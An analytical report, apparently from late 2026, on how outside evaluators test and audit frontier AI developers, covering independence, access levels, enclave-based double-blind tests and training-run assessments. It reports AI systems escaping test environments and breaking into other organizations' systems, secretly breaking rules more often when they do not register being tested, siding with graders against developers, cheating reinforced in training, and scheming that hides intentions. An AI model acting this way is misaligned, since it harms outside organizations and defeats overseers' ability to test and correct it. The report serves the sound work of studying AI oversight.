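Evidence about models' ability to find flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also given its members up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search, so the increase could reflect more searching as well as a better model. Separating the two effects would require giving an older model the same budget and the same code.

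The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed the earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws. That may be right, but curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been very little left to find.

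Epoch also cites AISLE, a startup that reported that small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the files that contained six such flaws, with no hints and three attempts per flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 found the right flaw in 1 of 18 attempts and Kimi K2 in none. The three models had six successes in total, which leaves five for the third model. The models often committed early to another plausible problem in the same file.

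This result counts against the idea that any decent model could easily find the same flaws. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better, because the researchers couldn't run it under the same conditions and Anthropic hasn't disclosed its full method. Three tries is also very few. A model that finds a flaw 40% of the time will miss it in all three tries about one time in five, and a company can run thousands of tries.

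Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget is unclear. The model probably helps more by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious, though the four false alarms at curl call for some caution. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to the charge that his coverage had been alarmist and put himself at 50/50 on the question in his title. For exploitation, that now looks too skeptical. The benchmarks cannot show whether Anthropic also enjoyed the publicity, which would be compatible with the model being dangerous.

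### Reasons for keeping results private

Security is the best reason for withholding detail. If Anthropic had published all the flaws that Mythos Preview found, attackers could have used them before anyone fixed the software. This reason applies only until a fix is widely installed. David and Gervais could run their experiment because evidence of the fixes had become public.

In the meantime, a developer can publish a hash of its description of a flaw, a short code calculated from the text. Changing one letter of the text changes the code, and working backward from the code to a long description is impractical. When the developer later releases the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. This doesn't show that the model found the flaw without help, which was the skeptic's question.

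In biology, a detailed test question could remain useful to an attacker for decades, so fixes don't solve the problem. Companies can still show such material to a trusted outside body, as STREAM recommends.

The case for protecting trade secrets is more mixed. A harness can take months to build, so a company has a commercial reason to keep it from rivals. Anthropic also argues that speeding up other developers is dangerous because they may build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. This argument also serves the company's commercial interests, though that doesn't make it wrong. It is a better reason to withhold how a model was trained than how many attempts it had on a test.

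Keeping test questions private guards against contamination, but it can conflict with a developer's policy of retaining prompts. Anthropic required everyone who used Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests didn't want a developer to hold its private questions, so it declined to run its verified tests. Both policies were understandable, but together they left the public without a verified score.

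Secrecy also means that outsiders may learn of a serious result only if the company decides to tell them. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it.

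These reasons hardly apply to much of what Reuel and colleagues found missing. Publishing the maximum length of an answer would give an attacker nothing useful and a rival very little. The same is true of the number of questions used to measure GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate, which OpenAI could have published without revealing the questions themselves.

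## What makes an outside evaluation independent

When a developer can't publish its evidence, it can show the evidence to an outside body and let that body report its findings. Readers then have to decide how far to trust that body, and the label "independent" is not much help. Epoch AI, for example, is an outside group, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

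It is more useful to break independence into parts and ask about each one:

- **Who chooses the question?** A company that sets the question can keep an evaluator away from its weak spots without influencing a single answer.
- **Who pays?** An evaluator that lives on a company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy.
- **Who controls access?** An evaluator that needs permission to come back next year has the same reason, even if no money changes hands.
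- **Who may edit?** Correcting a mistake, removing a trade secret and softening a conclusion are very different powers.
- **Who decides on publication?** If the company does, readers will see more good results than bad ones.

Independence also differs from expertise and from access. Simula's reviewers knew their subject and didn't work for Anthropic, but they had only documents to work from. A developer's own safety team has expertise and access without independence. A newly hired government inspector might have no ties to the company and a legal right to see everything, but lack the expertise to notice that a token limit had ruined a test.

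Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements. On Anthropic's definition, independent evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). (Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming one of its evaluators.)

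### Frontier AI auditing

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed that private auditors examine AI companies somewhat as accountants examine a company's books. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The auditors would see confidential information, check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

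The audits would cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behavior, such as errors that harm a user; the theft of models or data; and social effects, such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions, partly because a model can cause harm before release, while only the company's own staff are using it.

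Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly describes the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
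| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted, and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that it devotes a fifth of its computing power to safety research. At the lowest level, an auditor would work mostly from the company's own figures. At the highest, the auditor would have to establish that the company wasn't keeping a second set of figures.

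Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at AAL-1 because outside evaluators still have to take much on trust. Most work only from public information and publicly available products. Some developers give evaluators more access, but under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

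AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not currently achievable, for technical and organizational reasons, and the paper calls for research and pilot audits to change this. AAL-4 is hard because a company can copy a model's files, alter them and run them somewhere else, so inspecting one copy doesn't reveal what the others are doing.

The proposal also includes rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between a company and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If the public version needed redactions, the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would still get the full report. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors themselves. It would be modeled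 on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies.

Five of the paper's authors work at METR or Apollo Research, which would presumably do some of this auditing. Their involvement makes the paper less independent but better informed about how evaluations work.

### Who pays

Public companies pay the accountants who audit them, and AI companies could easily do the same. But an auditor who upsets a client may lose its business. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore alternatives to this arrangement.

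Donors can pay for outside evaluations, as they do at METR, which has never accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. AISI also supports METR, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Such donors usually have no model to sell, but they would struggle to fund enough staff to examine every important release. A government can also pay, as the UK does for AISI, but a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country has reason to stay on good terms with them. Insurers would want accurate audits, at least of the harms their policies cover, because inaccurate ones would cost them money.

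Developers could also pay fixed fees into a common fund, and a separate body could use it to choose and pay the auditors. Developers would still bear the cost, but they couldn't punish a strict auditor by hiring another. For routine audits this looks better than the alternatives, since the trouble with a company paying its auditor comes mostly from the company's power to choose and dismiss that auditor.

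Even METR depends on developers for "significant free tokens", which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering. Testing the best models is expensive, so the tokens are a substantial gift. It's hard to imagine METR softening a report to keep them, but its work would be harder if a developer withdrew them.

### What evaluators leave out about themselves

Readers can judge an evaluator's independence only if they know how the evaluation came about. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) drew on 25 earlier papers to design a template for reporting this in *Audit Cards*. They then graded how fully 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, covered the items in the template, giving 2 for full information, 1 for minimal and 0 for none.

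| Information | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested, and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who reviewed the work, and how to request corrections | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access, time and computing power they had | 0.35 |
| How the evaluators were chosen and who paid them | 0.15 |

Twelve of the 20 reports gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three covered their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations. Thirteen gave no information about access. Seventeen gave none about how the evaluators were selected or paid, and no report covered this fully.

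All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the government AI institutes scored zero for selection and payment, while the three reports that earned a point came from developers. Some of the reports came from developers testing their own models, where the question of how they chose the evaluator hardly arises, but this can't explain all the low scores.

The scores measure only what the reports disclosed. A report would get full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed it and why. METR took no money from AI companies, so its zeros aren't evidence of a hidden conflict of interest. A sentence about its funding would presumably have earned it a point. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 AI governance frameworks, including laws and company policies, and found that most gave little guidance on how to report an evaluation.

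### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By November 2026, METR was disclosing much more about its own position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the development of Anthropic's next models. Outsiders can't easily answer this from public information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument doesn't hold once the internal models are included.

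According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on its assessment of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It also saw measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

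METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

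METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled, AI added about 0.8 times the old rate and other causes added 0.2. If the rate is 1.4 times the old one, which is the lower estimate, AI added about 0.3. The doubling is also weak evidence about messier work, where success is harder to define and the benchmarks are a poor guide.

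The table applies the five parts of independence to this assessment.

| Question | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | Anthropic dropped one planned check partway through |
| Who paid? | METR paid for its staff, and Anthropic supplied free tokens |
| Who controlled access? | Anthropic |
| Who could edit? | Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
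| Who decided on publication? | METR, which could share its main conclusions freely |

Anthropic dropped a check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, though Anthropic presumably knew its own figures. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

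Anthropic used its editing power to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could list the types of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, but could not disclose their contents. Anthropic's reason is plausible for information of this kind, but the cuts leave readers unable to check METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

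This power doesn't always have such a large effect. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Except where the report notes otherwise, they held back nothing important to its conclusions. METR had given up much the same power in both projects, but readers got far more of the evidence in this one.

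Most people probably learned of the November assessment from the news. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, introduced it with the finding that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, and attributed this to "an independent monitoring group". That summary omitted the limit to well-specified tasks and the redactions.

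### The August risk report

Alongside the assessment, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August about the same subject. Anthropic's risk report had acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

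A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public sentence was consistent with that indicator. METR still found that the report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That is surely right, because most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would imagine a figure well below two, such as 1.5, and wouldn't guess that the company thought the acceleration might already have passed two.

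In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This finding required both access and independence. Someone with only the public report would have had no reason to doubt the sentence, while an Anthropic employee could have spotted the problem but would have needed the company's permission to publish it.

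### Whether developers act on the findings

An evaluator can be independent, expert and well informed and still have no effect. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of an effect. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings.

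Most of these findings didn't call for action by a particular company. The researchers kept 211 that reported a problem with an identifiable model or developer and might count as a safety hazard under developers' own policies. Of these, 179 met predefined criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding.

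They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings counted as having no response. A company that quietly repaired a fault, or described the repair without crediting the people who found it, would count as not having responded. Companies may also have security reasons to stay quiet while a weakness remains open. If companies had fixed half of the 154 problems without saying so, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the true share is closer to 57% or to the documented 14%, which is a good argument for requiring companies to reply publicly. A company could meet that requirement by explaining why it disagreed with a finding.

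The Belfer Center study, *Audit Cards* and *Frontier AI Auditing* all describe outside evaluation as too weak. Casper co-wrote all three, and Anka Reuel co-wrote the last two, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. The counts in the Belfer study don't depend on that agreement, although the researchers had to judge which responses were proportionate.

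### The case for developers testing their own models

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They know how they trained the model, which harness suits it, and which odd results probably come from a faulty setting. An outsider testing GPT-5.5 on simulated cyberattacks, for instance, might not have known to use compaction.

A developer's superior knowledge of its model doesn't guarantee that it will run the best test. On some tests, outsiders have obtained much higher scores from Anthropic's and Meta's models than the companies did. A developer may know how to get a higher score but have little reason to try when a low score would let it release the model. The obvious solution is for the developer to share its best harness and for the outsider to try to improve on it.

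Security is a stronger argument, because every outside body with access to unreleased models or training secrets gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported two incidents on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, others probed its public infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterward.

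A company can reduce this risk by keeping the information in its own building. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access similar to its own staff's. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers hired to break into their networks. The same confidentiality rules could apply to AI evaluators. However, an arrangement like Anthropic's makes evaluators more dependent on the company for access, because it can take back the equipment.

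The developers' remaining argument is speed. METR's assessment took 11 weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 while it was under way and Fable 5.2 four days after METR published the results. A company that had to wait for such a study before every release would release far fewer models. (Some people would consider that an advantage.)

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the pace of each check to what it examines. Auditors would periodically study slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a narrower review, and automated monitoring would cover systems that change daily. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse once any of them stopped being true. This would keep an 11-week study from delaying a release, but the narrower reviews would have to be fast enough to affect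 the decision.

### Credibility without power

Critics of the current arrangements worry that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill make it look accountable without being able to hold it accountable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding evaluators such as METR in AI companies, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank, however, can't dismiss its regulator over an unfavorable report. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

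METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. Enforcing such a rule in AI safety would exclude many of the people best able to do the work, because the field is small. That is a reason to train more evaluators and to disclose the ties in the meantime, but the ties can still do harm.

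METR has criticized Anthropic's reports, which is evidence that it isn't simply too friendly to the company. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and METR wrote that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Six months later it criticized the August report. The finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast is weaker evidence of independence, because a company preparing to sell shares may not mind investors hearing it. According to Mowshowitz, though, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the researchers weren't just confirming what they already believed.

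The November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote, support one part of the argument and weaken another. METR showed that it would criticize Anthropic in public, but Anthropic could drop a question, remove most of the best evidence and decide whether METR would be allowed back. METR notes that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the team of evaluators it began hosting that October. The team can therefore publish its verdict, but Anthropic can still require redactions, so readers may not see the reasons for it.

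*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, so outsiders should gather new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, about six weeks before the November assessment. Publishing the evidence would let scientists elsewhere reach their own conclusions and tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers have to take it on trust, as they would the company's own claims, even when the evaluator is honest.

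The November assessment fell well short of that standard, as METR's own disclosures show. It was probably still worth doing, because without it the public would have had only Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress get the full version, by subpoena if necessary. A congressional committee, unlike METR, could demand the missing pages whether or not Anthropic wanted to share them.

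## How a claim could be tested before release

Suppose a developer asks an independent evaluator to check one of its claims a few weeks before a release. The evaluator needs enough access to tell whether the model can't do a task or only refuses to. It needs to know how the developer set up the model and what the developer found in its own tests. It also needs time, staff who know the subject, and test questions the model hasn't seen, as well as some proof that the model it tests is the one customers will get.

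Few evaluators get all of this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that in July 2026 some testers were getting only days with a new model instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage cap kept them from running large tests before release. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

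### What each level of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. These access levels (ALs) describe what an evaluator can see, while the AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the evaluator can conclude |
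|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | The model's standing instructions, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model on new examples, change how it picks words, and see the probability of each word | Also the settings in use and detailed descriptions of internal tests | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold |
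| AL3, "white-box" | Also read and alter the model's internal states, and inspect the filters directly | Also the contents of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | The most accurate estimate available, and whether the company's own results hold up |

Suppose a model scores 20% on a virology test. If the evaluator has only the public product, a filter may have blocked most of the answers. At AL1, the evaluator can switch the filter off and use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. At AL2, the evaluator can retrain the model on some worked examples. If the score then jumps to 60%, the first result badly understated what the model could do. At AL3, the evaluator can also look inside the model for signs that it was failing on purpose.

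An evaluator should have somewhat deeper access to the model than users will, as *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* argued in 2024. If testers with better tools can't get a dangerous answer out of it, users probably can't either.

Word probabilities also save time. On a multiple-choice question, they show how likely the model is to choose each option, which the evaluator could otherwise only estimate by asking the question repeatedly. They help much less with a long programming task, where the model can proceed in a huge number of ways.

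In January 2026, practice fell short of even the lowest level, AL1, in the time given to outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days for AL1, following the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Companies had at times provided several parts of AL2, such as retraining and word probabilities, but none appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days or white-box access to a closed model. These findings rest on public documents, so companies may have given some evaluators more than they disclosed.

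The proposal is inconsistent about time. It describes evaluators at AL1 as having too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, but it gives them at least 20 business days, the same as at AL2, where evaluators are expected to do both. In any case, a week is too short to do much more than run existing tests.

Deeper access also creates risks and work for the developer. Evaluators can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a leaked account of how to get past the filters would help attackers. Company staff have to set up the access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. They think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach. That seems right, although their examples come from different companies and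 years, and nobody has shown that one company can provide everything AL2 requires before a release.

### Looking inside the model

The case for white-box access has become stronger because models increasingly recognize tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, cites an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo altered o3's reasoning about being tested. Removing that reasoning raised the rate at which the model secretly broke rules from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary access can't run this experiment because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through an answer.

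Reading a model's reasoning does not always reveal whether it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while measurements of its internal states suggested that it recognized one 6.5% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition, in both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehavior increased.

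From this, Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that a model always recognizes tests and that this always affects the results. The evidence doesn't support "always", since the effect was small in some experiments on other models. But evaluators can only find out how large the effect is for a new model by examining its internals, which is reason enough to give them access. These measurements also need checking, because a pattern that researchers label "this is a test" might partly track something else, such as odd wording.

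Apollo also proposes a parity rule, under which outsiders get any kind of access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. This would take fairly little extra work, because the company has already built the tools, but a company could avoid the obligation by never building them.

### Following the training run

Even full access to a model may come too late if testers get it only after training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which an AI pursues goals its developers don't want while hiding its intentions or abilities. A finished model that schemes could escape detection if it chose carefully when to act on its goals and testers couldn't follow its reasoning. Apollo thinks the signs may be easier to see partway through training, before the model has learned to hide them, but is very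 uncertain about this. It proposes three kinds of assessment.

| Assessment | What outsiders examine | Main risk or cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Copies of the model saved during training, and their reasoning | Rivals could use the reasoning to train their own models if a lot of it leaked |
| Data inspection | The examples, practice tasks and rewards used in training | Evaluators learn valuable methods |
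| Process review | A log of what went wrong in training and how staff responded | Staff have to keep the log, though it reveals fewer secrets than the data |

A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can download. Ideas are harder to protect because an evaluator who learns how a rival developer computes its rewards can't unlearn it, so that developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data from between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

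The process review checks for a danger that the other two could miss. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning and add examples of nicer reasoning to the training data. Doing this once may be sensible, but after dozens of rounds the model may have learned only to write reasoning that staff like. Reviewers would need the log to find out how many rounds there had been.

There is some evidence that a model's tendencies change a lot during training. MINT's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, a digest that also covers Apollo's proposal, describes an experiment on checkpoints from an o3 training run. In one scenario, an early checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late one 87% of the time. This doesn't fit Apollo's worry, because anyone testing the late checkpoint would have seen the problem. The results of o3's safety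 training fit it better, because by the end the model had almost stopped reasoning about its overseers.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, and outside reviewers investigated only part of what happened. METR's reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, but according to MINT, the agreed scope excluded how the behavior had arisen in training. OpenAI reported that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it, but nobody outside the company has checked this.

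Apollo wants to carry out such assessments itself, so it stands to benefit if they become standard. But it rightly points out that the training run can be assessed during training, whereas testing the finished model can delay its release.

### A test that hides the questions and the model

An evaluator needs to keep its questions secret so that they don't end up in training data, and a developer needs to keep its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) secret so that nobody can copy it. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call it "mutual privacy" when both needs are met. Usually one side has to accept less privacy. For example, if the evaluator sends its questions over the internet to the developer's computers, the developer could keep them even if it has promised not to.

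In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which neither the developer nor the tester had to reveal confidential information to the other. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) summarize the test in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in *Double Blind Evals*. AVERI tested the model on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

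Both tests used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory. Even the owner of the computer shouldn't be able to read it. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its prompts and any grading code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers. The pilot used a machine in Google's cloud with a single NVIDIA H100 chip.
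3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and checks that it is the software they agreed on.
4. If necessary, the parties exchange dummy versions of the model and the test so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Each party sends its code and secret material to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
6. Each party reads the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out, and approves it.
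7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties chose.

In the sixth step, each party has to approve code it can't fully read. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Without knowing what the hidden code does, the evaluator can then know that it can't leak the prompts. In AVERI's run, only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, and its staff graded them.

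The pilot didn't fully achieve this design. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection because rewriting Gemini's software to put all of it through the check would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its public source code, which would have confirmed exactly what was running. Google's own service signed and verified the fingerprint.

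Because of all three gaps, the evaluator has to trust Google. An enclave normally protects its users from the cloud company, which could cheat only with the chip maker's help. But here Google was the cloud company, the model's owner and the party that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is a stronger claim than the technical report supports. More accurately, Google would have had to misuse its own code or services to see them. There is no sign that it did, and the arrangement is still far better than sending the prompts to Google in readable form.

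An audit of WhatsApp's enclave system shows how such protections can fail. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them serious. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for such a protected area.) WhatsApp's system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to load harmful code without changing the fingerprint. Nobody has reported this fault in the Google pilot, but a correct fingerprint is only reassuring if it covers everything that can affect the software.

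The partners published no safety score. According to MINT, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures. The technical report doesn't explain why the score stayed private. Most likely, the partners withheld it because they were testing the method on a model already on sale, with too few prompts for a meaningful score. But the procedure lets the parties choose who sees the result, so a developer could use it to keep a bad score private. The pilot is therefore evidence that this kind of test is possible, but readers can't use it to judge whether Gemini is safe.

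It was still a big advance on the previous attempt. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Anthropic and the UK's institute tried the method in 2024 using only public material. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the test had five questions. OpenMined makes the software that both projects used.

Larger models will need many chips working together, which the partners haven't yet tried. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of an enclave below 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* similarly says that the parties still have to agree on what the sealed system should do and what happens when it goes wrong, however much they trust each other.

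### Proving that it is the same model

Attestation, the signed fingerprint that an enclave provides, doesn't by itself show that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. In the pilot, Google supplied the weights.

A developer can give the evaluator a hash of the weights (a short code calculated from them) before the test. If the developer later releases a model with the same hash, the weights are identical. However, customers can't calculate the hash if the weights stay secret. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the audited model in an enclave after release as well, so that users can verify that they are talking to the same model, and they have built a prototype.

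The same weights can behave differently for customers depending on the filters, standing instructions, effort setting and harness, so a record of the tested version has to include them. This is how a configuration fault could keep the UK's institute from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards, even though the underlying model may have been the same.

A longer test makes it harder to ensure that the model tested is the one released, because the developer may keep improving the model in the meantime. Comparing hashes can show that the weights have changed, but not whether the change matters. The evaluator then has to repeat at least part of the test on the new version.

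### Testing an 80% claim

By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Evaluators still have to decide what to test and what would count as failure.

A developer might want to announce that its new model "solves 80% of tasks of this type", where the tasks are fixing reported bugs in payroll software. An evaluator could test this invented claim as follows.

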